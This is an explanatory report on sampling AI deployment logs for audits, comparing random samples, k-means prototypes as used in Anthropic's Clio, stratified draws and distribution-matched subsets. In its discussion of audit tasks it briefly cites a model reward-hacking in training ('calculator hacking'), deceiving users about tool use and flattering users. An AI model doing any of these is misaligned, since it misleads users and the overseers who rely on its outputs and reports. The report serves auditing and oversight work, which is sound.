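# Can Distribution-Preserving Samples of Deployment Logs Replace k-Means Prototypes in AI Audits?

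## What does an auditor need from a sample of transcripts?

An AI audit is an examination of how an AI system behaves, by the company that built it or by an outsider. Many audits test a system before its release. Others examine its behavior after release using the deployment log, the record of what users and the system said and did in real use. A popular system's log is too long for anyone to read closely, so the auditor picks a small part, reads it carefully and uses it to draw conclusions about the rest.

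An auditor can sort the log into groups of similar conversations with k-means, a clustering method, and read one typical conversation from each group. Or the auditor can search for a small set of conversations with the same statistical make-up as the whole log. The two methods can select very different conversations, and which selection is better depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

### What a log contains

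An auditor reads transcripts, each of which records one conversation with a chatbot or one run of an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, lists what a transcript can contain: inputs (user messages, prompts and instructions), outputs (replies, written reasoning and tool calls), the results that tools return, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

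By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues name three obstacles besides volume in *Clio* (2024), their paper on a tool Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models. Users put private and business matters into their chats, reading other people's conversations all day is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and a company that releases usage data reveals information about its customers to competitors. OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog in June 2026 that evaluators outside the labs generally cannot access this evidence at all.

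Software can process transcripts that people cannot read. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* used automated tools to sort 1.5 million conversations, and no researcher read a user's message. This kind of analysis is also cheap, as Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a million would cost under $500. This raises the question of why an auditor would sample at all.

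A quick automated pass over transcripts mostly finds what its instructions describe. Dubois and colleagues tried a keyword search for refusals in the transcripts of an agent evaluation, and it missed refusals that used other words. Language models do better at this task, but they sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. Even a strong model with a generous budget is usually given a narrow question. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade about 1.3 million conversations, but each grader checked only the final reply, for one kind of misbehaviour. Close reading means paying enough attention to notice what nobody asked about, and it takes a person or a very capable model supervised by a person. That attention is scarce, so an audit budget has to ration it.

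### From transcript to embedding

Any method that selects transcripts by their content must measure how similar two transcripts are. The usual measure starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with texts of similar meaning placed close together. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how an embedding is made. The embedding model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then turns each token into a list of numbers that also reflects the tokens around it. A pooling step combines these lists into one, often by taking a plain average. The result has the same length for every text, typically between a few hundred and a few thousand numbers.

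To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, one commonly takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

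Which texts count as similar depends on how the embedding model was trained. Baidya points out that a model trained to place paraphrases side by side will not necessarily place a question next to its correct answer. This matters to an auditor because an embedding may well place a conversation in which the system refuses to explain how to make a poison next to one in which it explains, since the two may share the same topic and nearly all their vocabulary.

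Long transcripts are also a problem because embedding models cut off text beyond a maximum length, so a long agent run has to be split or shortened first. In Clio, a language model writes a short summary of each conversation, and the embedding represents that summary. Any method that selects by embedding therefore misses whatever the summary leaves out. The summariser's instructions also affect which conversations are placed close together. Summaries of the topic put conversations on the same topic near each other, while summaries of the user's prompting style would group them differently. Tamkin and colleagues had people check 200 summaries, half from random conversations and half from conversations with a safety flag, and 96% were accurate. The errors were mainly in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests. It usually kept the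 more harmful ones, which is reassuring as long as the summariser recognises the harm.

### Three audit tasks

Some auditors start with a behaviour that is already defined and want to measure its prevalence, the share of transcripts that show it. Williams and colleagues track 20 such categories, including sexual content that breaks the rules and deceiving the user about tool use. They report rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. These estimates are useful only with a reliable margin of error. A company comparing two versions of a model, for example, needs to know whether a misbehaviour became more common, and it can't tell that from knowing only that the misbehaviour occurs.

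Mapping is a different task, in which the auditor asks what people use the system for. The worst mistake is to miss a whole kind of use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that three topics (practical guidance, seeking information, writing) cover nearly 80% of conversations. Clio's map of Claude use is much finer, with thousands of clusters, including one for interpreting dreams and another in which Claude acts as Dungeon Master for tabletop games. Mapping overlaps a little with estimating prevalence, because a map with percentages is also a set of prevalence estimates. But an auditor who lists the uses correctly and gets one percentage wrong by a point has still mapped the system.

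The hardest task is to find failures nobody has named. An auditor can't write a grader for a behaviour without a description of it, and may not even know which part of the log to search. Tamkin and colleagues call these failures "unknown unknowns". They also warn that some misuse is invisible in any single conversation; Clio's clusters helped Anthropic uncover a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Williams and colleagues give the example of "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, a new form of reward hacking, which means collecting the reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A single clear example can be enough, because someone can then define the failure and measure its prevalence.

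### One log, three meanings of "representative"

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company's log holds 1,000,000 transcripts, and an auditor can read only 1,000 of them closely. The log includes 100 transcripts (0.01%) of one dangerous kind of conversation, which the auditor does not know about.

The company offers the auditor a "representative" sample, but people use the word in several ways. The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller catalogued these uses in 1979, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies their catalogue to machine learning. One use, nicknamed "the Emperor's new clothes", is to claim that data are representative without giving any reason.

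Another sense is the miniature, in which every group has the same relative size in the sample as in the population. Chatterji and colleagues need this sense when they report shares of use from a "representative sample", as does anyone who estimates prevalence. In the invented log, each transcript in the sample stands for 1,000, so the dangerous kind's proportional share of the sample is a tenth of a transcript. No sample of whole transcripts can match that share. It will either contain none of them or contain one and overstate their share tenfold.

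A coverage sample, also called a Noah's Ark sample, includes at least one member of every relevant group, regardless of how common each group is. This suits an auditor who wants a map of the kinds of transcripts in the logs. A dangerous kind of transcript is guaranteed one place in the sample, but only if a person or an algorithm has recognised it as a group.

An auditor hunting for failures would want as many of the 100 transcripts as possible to contain one. Few statisticians would call such a sample representative, though people do ask for samples that "represent the risks". It is nearly the opposite of another sense of "representative", the typical case near the average. Dubois and colleagues recommend a step in this direction, deliberate oversampling. They advise that if conversations about mental health crises are 5% of the log but critical to the assessment, they should make up more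 than 5% of the transcripts the auditor reads.

The same 100 transcripts should therefore fill 0.1, 1 or 100 places in the sample, depending on the task. No method of choosing 1,000 transcripts meets all three requirements.

### The baseline

A simple random sample is a subset of transcripts drawn so that every subset of that size is equally likely. Drawing one takes a few lines of code and requires no embeddings or clustering. A more complex method has to perform better than random sampling to justify the extra work.

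Statisticians took decades to settle on random selection. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the debate to 1895, when Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a partial survey could be an "approximate miniature" of a country. Some colleagues thought the idea dangerous. By the 1920s most statisticians accepted sampling but disagreed about how to do it. One camp favoured purposive selection, which means choosing a sample that matches the population on facts already known. In one teaching example, a statistician who wants to estimate the average length of people's right arms, and already has records of their left arms, could pick people whose left arms are about average. This works because the two lengths are closely correlated. Most things a survey asks about are not so closely correlated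 with a known fact, and practitioners who tried the method ran into problems. In 1934 a paper by Jerzy Neyman helped to establish random selection as the standard.

A subset that matches the log's embeddings is a purposive sample, chosen in the hope that it will also represent the system's behaviour. If embeddings track the behaviour closely, matching should help. A random sample does not depend on that correlation, because on average it represents every feature of the log correctly, including those that nobody recorded. However, any single random sample can be unrepresentative by chance, which matching is meant to prevent.

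Suppose the system flatters the user in 5% of the transcripts in the invented log, and an auditor reads 1,000 of them chosen at random. The standard error of the estimated prevalence is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true prevalence and *n* is the number of transcripts read. Here it is about 0.7 percentage points, so roughly 19 in 20 such samples would give an estimate between 3.6% and 6.4%. The margin hardly depends on the size of the log, and would be almost the same even if the log held a billion transcripts.

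A random sample can easily miss the dangerous kind of transcript because it is so rare. If a fraction *p* of transcripts are dangerous, the chance that *n* random readings include at least one is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people still understand research that AI systems carry out, applies the same reasoning to show that with a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits catch at least one failure 99% of the time. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 1,000 readings have about a 9.5% chance of including a dangerous transcript, and reaching 99% would take roughly 45,000 readings. Finding none in 1,000 readings doesn't prove much either, since at the usual 95% confidence level it rules out only a total above about 3,000 such transcripts, thirty times the true number.

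### What would replace what

*Distributional Clustering* (Krishna, Mak and Joseph, 2019) distinguishes two uses of clustering, finding groups of similar items and reducing a dataset to a few points that represent the whole. This report considers replacing k-means only for the second use. An auditor who wants a map of the logs with named regions still needs some way to form groups, regardless of which transcripts are chosen for reading.

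To choose k-means prototypes, an auditor who can read 1,000 transcripts divides the log into 1,000 clusters and takes one transcript from each, usually the one nearest the cluster's centre. Krishna and colleagues object that k-means centres distort the distribution of the data, and they propose points that preserve it. The candidate replacement for k-means prototypes follows the same idea. It is a matched subset of 1,000 transcripts whose embeddings have nearly the same distribution as those of the whole log. Kernel herding is one way to choose such a subset. It keeps the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between the two distributions, small.

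If one cluster contains 5,000 requests for help with spreadsheets and another contains 60 conversations that resemble little else in the log, each cluster gets one prototype. A matched subset would include about five of the spreadsheet requests and most likely none of the 60 conversations.

For estimating prevalence, the matched subset has to produce smaller errors than the 0.7 points that random reading already achieves. Beating only the prototypes would be a weak result. For mapping, it must still include the small groups that prototypes reach. For finding unnamed failures, the figure to beat is 9.5%, and matching the log more closely could lower the subset's chances, because the dangerous transcripts' proportional share of a sample of 1,000 is only a tenth of one transcript.

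## How are k-means clusters used to study deployment logs?

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented use of k-means on a deployment log. Its main output is a list of groups of similar transcripts, each with a label and a size. An auditor who wants 1,000 transcripts to read needs a sample instead, though the same clusters could help to choose it.

### Lloyd's algorithm

The analyst first chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The aim of k-means is to place *k* centres so that this sum is as small as possible:

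Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*(*x*ᵢ)‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of transcript *i*, and *c*(*x*ᵢ) is the nearest cluster centre. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two embeddings *u* and *v* is 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*), so transcripts with high cosine similarity are also close in distance.

Nobody can check every way of dividing a million transcripts. Most analysts use a shortcut that Stuart Lloyd published in 1982, in a paper on turning signals into digital code:

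1. Pick *k* starting centres, for example *k* embeddings chosen at random.
2. Assign each embedding to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no embedding changes cluster.

Suppose six transcripts had embeddings of one number each (1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12) and the two starting centres were 1 and 2. In the first round, the centre at 1 keeps only its own point. The other five points go to the centre at 2, which moves to their average, 7.6. Now 2 and 3 are closer to 1 than to 7.6, so they switch to the first cluster. The centres move to the new averages, 2 and 11. No point changes cluster after that, so the algorithm stops.

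Neither step can increase the sum, because moving a point to its nearest centre never lengthens its distance, and the average of a group is the position with the smallest total squared distance to its members. So the algorithm always stops, but sometimes at a bad division. For example, suppose the points are the four corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high, and the starting centres are the midpoints of the top and bottom edges. Lloyd's algorithm groups the two top corners together and the two bottom corners together, then stops at once with a sum of 16. Grouping the two left corners and the two right corners would give a sum of 1. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several sets of starting centres and keep the result with the smallest sum.

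The final centres are called centroids. A centroid is an average of many embeddings and usually doesn't correspond to any text, so an auditor reads a prototype instead.

### Clio's pipeline

Clio begins with a random sample of the log, which Tamkin and colleagues drew in two ways. For some analyses they sampled whole conversations with equal probability. For others they sampled Claude's replies and kept the conversation each came from, which favours long conversations because one with 30 replies is roughly 30 times as likely to be included as one with a single reply. An auditor who receives a "random sample" of a log should ask which method was used.

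A language model then answers a set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. Some answers are single values, such as the language used or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. Others are summaries of at most two sentences that omit names and other identifying details. Clio turns the summaries for one facet, such as the user's request, into embeddings of 768 numbers and clusters them with k-means.

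*k* can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without it showing up as a separate cluster. Tamkin and colleagues also tried other clustering methods and found that k-means worked "surprisingly well", even though they think types of conversation vary continuously, with few clear gaps. The borders between clusters are therefore somewhat arbitrary.

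To label a cluster, Claude reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centroid. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that should fit the members but not the neighbours. The label usually describes most of a cluster well but represents unusual transcripts poorly. If 5 of a cluster's 1,000 transcripts are dangerous, the 50 sampled summaries have about a 23% chance of including any of them. Claude is also told to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, so one dangerous summary among 50 would probably not change the label.

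Thousands of labels are too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy above them. It embeds the labels, uses k-means again to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to one of those left, and renames the categories to match what they contain. An analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down to individual clusters.

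Tamkin and colleagues estimate a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45.00 for summarizing them (extracting facets) and $3.75 for labelling clusters. The estimate includes nothing for k-means itself. Another way of choosing transcripts would still incur the $45.00 cost if it started from the same summaries.

Their estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, the invented log of 1,000,000 transcripts would have 10,000 clusters. Even reading one transcript per cluster, the auditor could cover only a tenth of them.

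### How accurate are the clusters?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written on assigned topics, covering 15 languages and 20 broad categories. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

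The figure fell to 84% on a second set, which had 18 categories of harmful or unethical requests. Tamkin and colleagues blame this partly on Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the writing and the analysis of the test conversations, and partly on overlapping categories.

People also checked 5,904 cluster assignments from real traffic and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster clearly did not belong there.

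These are good results for mapping, but the test included no rare categories. The 20 categories averaged nearly 1,000 transcripts each. If the dangerous kind had been as rare as in the invented log (0.01%), it would have made up only about two of the 19,476 transcripts. Clio could have misclassified both without visibly changing the 94% result.

### Use in safety investigations

Clusters are most useful for safety when the problem consists of many similar conversations. Besides the search-engine spammers, Clio found a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these accounts varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but the summaries of their conversations were still close together.

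Anthropic also ran Clio when it thought unexpected uses were likely. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and its safety staff looked through clusters of conversations that used this ability. Before the US elections that year, a model picked out conversations related to American politics, Clio clustered them, and staff reviewed the clusters. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. Filtering before clustering can help reveal rare behaviour. A kind of conversation too rare to notice in clusters of the whole log can fill several clusters after filtering, but someone has to know what to filter for.

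A third use was to check other safety tools. Anthropic uses automatic classifiers to flag harmful conversations. For each cluster in a random sample of 500,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share the classifiers flagged with the average concern score Claude gave. The two correlated at *r* = 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The most useful clusters were those where the two measures disagreed. The classifiers often flagged people seeking résumé help and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

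The 0.71 describes cluster averages, which can agree well even when the two measures disagree about many individual conversations. Another limitation is that the concern scores come from a model, although its ranking of 200 conversations matched people's fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.84). An auditor could use such a comparison to choose which conversations to read, but would have to read them to learn which of the two tools was wrong.

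### Minimum cluster sizes

A very small cluster might reveal something about a particular person. Clio therefore discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts when Anthropic uses it for research. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) counted a task as present only if it had at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

In the invented log, the 100 dangerous transcripts could pass that test if Clio processed the whole log, k-means put them in one cluster, and they came from enough accounts. A random sample of 100,000 transcripts would contain only about ten of them, so the rule would remove them even if k-means grouped them perfectly.

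Anthropic does not apply the minimum cluster sizes in safety investigations, and a few authorised employees can trace those results back to individual accounts. An outside auditor who receives only the research output does not see the smallest clusters.

Dropping the minimums doesn't help find a single strange conversation, because k-means will put it into whichever cluster is nearest. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential events, such as one example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

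### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Since 2024 Anthropic has relied less on clusters for its percentages. Handa and colleagues used Clio to study which jobs people do with Claude, but for their main results a model assigned each conversation directly to one of nearly 20,000 tasks in a US government database of occupations. They then repeated the analysis with clusters from about 2.8 million conversations, assigning each whole cluster to a task. The two methods' shares correlated at 0.95 or better for broad occupational categories, but the lowest correlation was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Some of the disagreement comes from the database, where many tasks are near-duplicates. Still, a share based on clusters is much more reliable for "computer and mathematical occupations" than for one particular kind of debugging, and most behaviours that worry an auditor are at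 least that narrow.

In the same year, a study of emotional conversations combined fixed categories with open-ended clustering. For the study, Anthropic drew 4,459,238 conversations at random from two weeks in April 2025.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people handing consequential tasks to Claude. The researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The three groups tested their questions on WildChat,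 a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic.

Anthropic's guidance for these researchers, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), confirms that the tool still uses k-means and warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. One topic can be split across several clusters. Clusters below the minimum size may be merged, so a published cluster sometimes combines unrelated activities. A label can also sound worse than the typical conversation under it, partly because the instructions slightly favour names that describe harm. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence, and clusters only for learning what each category contains.

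Anthropic now publishes figures on topics such as the 2026 US midterm elections. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations were about elections and voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was above 5% on Election Day, so a sample from one week can badly misrepresent another.

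Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations in the earlier analysis. In a sample of 250,000, that would be five conversations, too few to meet a minimum of 15. Five is also too few to estimate the rate precisely, because a count of five could occur by chance if the expected number were anywhere from about 2 to 12.

Other developers have built similar pipelines. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) groups customers' complaints with HDBSCAN, a method that forms clusters where points are dense and can leave outliers unclustered, then uses a language model to name the clusters. The unclustered complaints might be worth reading separately in an audit. *Urania* (2025) adds formal privacy guarantees to a pipeline that uses k-means, while *CALLIOPE* (2026) offers such guarantees without embeddings.

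### Three ways to read from clusters

Krishna and colleagues' objection that k-means centres distort the distribution of the data does not apply to Clio's percentages, because Clio never uses equally weighted centres to represent the traffic. It counts every transcript in a cluster, so a cluster of 5,000 counts fifty times as much as a cluster of 100. Its labels come from randomly chosen members of each cluster.

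An auditor with limited time might read only one transcript from each cluster. Suppose k-means divides the invented log of one million transcripts into 500 large clusters of 1,900 transcripts each and 500 small clusters of 100 each. The system flatters the user in 3% of the transcripts in every large cluster and 43% of those in every small one, or 5% overall.

With one prototype per cluster, the auditor reads the transcript nearest each centroid and counts them all equally. Half of the transcripts read then come from small clusters that hold only 5% of the log. Even if flattery were as common in the prototypes as in the other members of their clusters, the estimated flattery rate would be about 23%. The prototypes can still give a good overview of the log, because they include one transcript from every cluster.

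**Prototypes weighted by cluster size** correct that error. Each prototype from a large cluster counts for 1,900 transcripts and each one from a small cluster for 100, which brings the expected estimate back to 5% under the same generous assumption. That assumption is doubtful because a prototype is the most central member of its cluster, and flattery may be more common at the edges, such as in long conversations where the user keeps asking for reassurance. If none of the central transcripts contain flattery, the estimate is 0% whatever the weights. The auditor also has no margin of error to show how far off the estimate might be, because the prototypes were not chosen at random.

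With **random draws within clusters**, the auditor picks a random member of each cluster and applies the same weights. The estimate is now correct on average, no matter where in the clusters the flattery lies, and even if the clusters make no sense. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and each cluster is a stratum, a group sampled at its own rate.

Sampling by cluster doesn't automatically beat a simple random sample. Drawing one transcript from each of the 1,000 clusters gives a standard error of about 0.73 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.69 points from 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from the whole log, because half of the transcripts still come from clusters that hold a twentieth of the traffic. If the auditor instead draws 950 transcripts from the pooled large clusters and 50 from the pooled small ones, the error falls to about 0.63 points. This gain over the simple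 random sample is modest even though flattery depends strongly on the cluster in this example.

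## How do k-means centres distort the data, and can clustering be repaired?

Krishna and colleagues' objection to k-means centres comes from an old engineering problem. A device that stores each measurement in eight bits can record only 256 values, and its designer has to decide where on the scale to put them. Choosing the values that minimise the average squared error is the k-means problem with 256 centres. Engineers call this quantisation, or vector quantisation when each measurement is a list of numbers, as an embedding is. They have known for decades that the centres with the smallest error do not follow the distribution of the data.

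### Where the centres go

Panter and Dite published the one-dimensional answer in 1951. Paul Zador extended the theory to any number of dimensions in the 1960s, and a textbook by Graf and Luschgy gives the modern proofs. Let *f* be the density of the data, meaning the share of the data per unit of volume around a point, and let *p* now stand for the number of dimensions. As the number of centres *n* grows, the density of the best centres becomes proportional to

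*f*^(*p*/(*p* + 2))

The exponent is always below 1, so the centres are spread more evenly than the data, with too few in dense regions and too many in sparse ones. According to *Universal L^s-rate-optimality of L^r-optimal quantizers by dilatation and contraction* (Sagna, 2007), this result requires that the data have a density and that extreme values be rare enough for the average of the distance raised to a power slightly above 2 to be finite.

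Quattrocchi (2024), in *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures*, derives the exponent in a few lines. Let *g* be the density of the centres. In a region where the centres have density *g*, each one has a volume of about 1/(*ng*) to itself, so a typical data point lies about (*ng*)^(−1/*p*) from its nearest centre. The average squared distance over all the data is then roughly

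*n*^(−2/*p*) ∫ *f* *g*^(−2/*p*)

In the best arrangement, moving a few centres from one region to another cannot lower this total. So *f* *g*^(−2/*p* − 1) must have the same value everywhere, which makes *g* proportional to *f*^(*p*/(*p* + 2)).

An example with two roads of equal length shows why. Suppose eight ninths of the data lie evenly along one road, one ninth lie evenly along the other, and we have 90 centres to place. Sharing the centres in proportion to the data would put 80 on the busy road and 10 on the quiet one. The gaps between centres would then be eight times as wide on the quiet road as on the busy one, and squaring the distances makes wide gaps add disproportionately to the error. The split with the lowest squared error is 60 and 30, and the proportional split has more than three times as much.

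For a one-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1, the density is proportional to exp(−*x*²/2). With *p* = 1 the exponent is 1/3, so the density of the centres is proportional to exp(−*x*²/6), which is a normal distribution with variance 3. In the limit, 8.3% of the centres lie more than three of the data's standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% of the data, so this region has about 30 times too many centres. Krishna and colleagues show the effect with 100 centres fitted to 100,000 simulated points. The centres' distribution has visibly heavier tails than the data's.

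The centres are easy to correct when the data are normal. In *p* dimensions they spread like a normal distribution whose variance is (*p* + 2)/*p* times too large, so multiplying each centre's distance from the mean by √(*p*/(*p* + 2)) restores the right spread. Sagna proves a general version of this rescaling. The correction works for normal data because a stretched normal distribution is still normal, but a log with thousands of topics has no such simple shape.

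### Which dimension counts?

The exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions rises. The last column of the table below shows the ratio of centres in two regions of equal volume, one holding 100 times as much data as the other. If centres were distributed in proportion to the data, the ratio would be 100 in every row.

| Dimensions (*p*) | Exponent *p*/(*p* + 2) | Variance of the centres, for normal data with variance 1 | Centres in the dense region for each one in the sparse region |
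|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 49 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 66 |
| 26 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 72 |
| 81 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 89 |
| 768 | 0.997 | 1.003 | 99 |

The distortion would be negligible if Clio's embeddings filled all 768 of their dimensions, as the theorem requires, but text embeddings probably don't. If they lie on or near a curved surface with fewer dimensions, Quattrocchi's argument applies to the surface, because its dimension determines how quickly distances to the nearest centre shrink as centres are added.

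The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of dimensions they really use. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimates it for 10,000 passages from English Wikipedia by comparing each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The two distances tend to be almost equal when the intrinsic dimension is high and often differ a lot when it is low.

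The tests included models that accept an instruction about what the embedding is for. With an instruction to prepare text for clustering, estimates of the effective *p* ran from about 11 to 26, even for models that output 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. Instructions for search queries gave estimates between 32 and 81, so the same text can have a different effective *p* depending on the instruction. Truncating the embeddings supports the low estimates for some models. Keeping only the first 128 of 3,584 numbers lowered one model's score on clustering tests by about 0.8 points, although an older model lost about 13 points when cut to the same length. Summaries of chats may differ from Wikipedia passages, but an exponent between 0.85 and 0.93 is a better guess for a log than 0.997.

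Even an exponent near 1 can leave a large distortion, because densities in many dimensions differ enormously. Suppose a log has two groups of equal size, a tight group of requests for help with résumés and a loose group of role-play conversations. The two clouds of embeddings have the same shape, but the role-play cloud is twice as wide. At *p* = 20 it fills about a million times the volume (2^20), so its density is a million times lower. For well-separated groups like these, the formula gives each a number of centres proportional to

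(size × width²)^(*p*/(*p* + 2))

The role-play group gets about 3.5 times as many centres as the résumé group, or 78% of the total. With more dimensions, the ratio rises towards 4. The distortion within each group fades as dimensions are added, but k-means still over-represents varied groups relative to repetitive ones.

The size of a group still strongly affects how many centres k-means gives it. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) wanted an even spread of concepts for training AI models, and found that k-means would not provide it. When they divided a collection of web images into 10,000 clusters, 300 of the clusters represented "website". They explain this with Zador's result, which implies that in high dimension the centres are distributed much like the data.

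### Weighting the centres

These distortions arise when all centres count equally. Weighting each centre by the number of transcripts in its cluster, as in Clio's percentages, removes most of the problem.

Suppose four transcripts have one-number embeddings of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Two-cluster k-means groups the first three, with a centre at 2, and leaves the fourth alone, with a centre at 10. The unweighted average of the centres is 6, but the average of the data is 4. Weighting the centres by their clusters' shares of the transcripts, three quarters and one quarter, gives 4.

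This always works because each centre is the average of its own cluster. Mathematicians call this property stationarity, and *New Weak Error bounds and expansions for Optimal Quantization* (2019) singles it out as especially useful. Any weighted sum of the embedding's entries also keeps its exact average.

The weighted centres lose some variance. In the example, the data have a variance of 12.5 and the weighted centres have a variance of 12. The missing 0.5 is the variance within the first cluster, which a single centre cannot show.

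Weighting also repairs the overall density. Clusters take up more room where the data are sparse, and the share of the data in each cluster is proportional to *f*^(2/(*p* + 2)). Multiplying this share by the density of the centres gives *f* again. Optimal k-means centres with their weights are also at least as close to the data in squared Wasserstein distance as any other *n* points with any weights, including a matched subset of the same size. This measure is the average squared distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

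Weighted centres omit only the variance within clusters, but even with 1,000 centres that can be much of the total. Information theory shows that, for normal data in *p* dimensions, *n* centres leave at least a fraction *n*^(−2/*p*) of the variance inside the clusters. With 1,000 centres, this minimum is 0.1% in two dimensions, 28% in 11, 50% in 20 and 59% in 26. Real embeddings fall into groups, so k-means may do better on them than on a single normal cloud. Still, an auditor who is told that weighted centres preserve the distribution should ask how much of the variance lies within the clusters, which the company can compute from the sum that k-means minimises.

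An auditor also reads prototypes rather than centroids, and the centroids' exactness doesn't carry over to them. A cluster of transcripts at 1, 2 and 6 has its centroid at 3, but the nearest transcript is at 2. As the flattery example showed, a behaviour concentrated at the edges of clusters can be missing from the prototypes, whatever their weights.

Another repair keeps the weights equal and makes the clusters equal in size. In the invented log, k-means could be required to form 1,000 clusters of exactly 1,000 transcripts each. Quattrocchi studies this version of the problem and argues informally that the density of centres should then follow *f* itself, since each region's share of the centres must match its share of the data. The Wasserstein distance is at least as large as with freely weighted centres. But if an auditor draws one transcript at random from each cluster, every transcript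 has the same chance of selection, so the auditor can estimate a prevalence from the sample without weights.

### Lowering the power

Krishna and colleagues change what the algorithm minimises by raising the distance from each data point to its nearest centre to a power *r* instead of squaring it. (They write the power as *k*, which is unrelated to the *k* in k-means.) The density of the best centres then tends to *f*^(*p*/(*p* + *r*)). Setting *r* = 2 gives ordinary k-means. In one dimension, *r* = 1 gives an exponent of 1/2. For normal data, the variance of the centres falls from 3 at *r* = 2 to 2 at *r* = 1 and 1.1 at *r* = 0.1. As *r* approaches zero, the exponent approaches 1 and the distortion disappears. They call the result distributional clustering.

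Setting *r* to exactly zero would be useless, because any distance to the power zero is 1 and all arrangements would tie. Krishna and colleagues therefore average the *r*-th powers, take the *r*-th root of the average, and let *r* shrink. The limit is the geometric mean of the distances. Minimising it is the same as minimising the sum of their logarithms:

Σᵢ log ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*(*x*ᵢ)‖

With logarithms, halving a distance lowers the average by the same amount whether the distance was large or small. Wide gaps therefore no longer attract extra centres, and only the number of data points that end up closer to a centre matters. On the two roads, this criterion puts 80 centres on the busy road and 10 on the quiet one, exactly in proportion to the data. Quattrocchi's style of argument gives the same answer in general, because the average logarithm depends on the centres only through −(1/*p*) ∫ *f*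 log *g*, which is smallest when *g* equals *f*.

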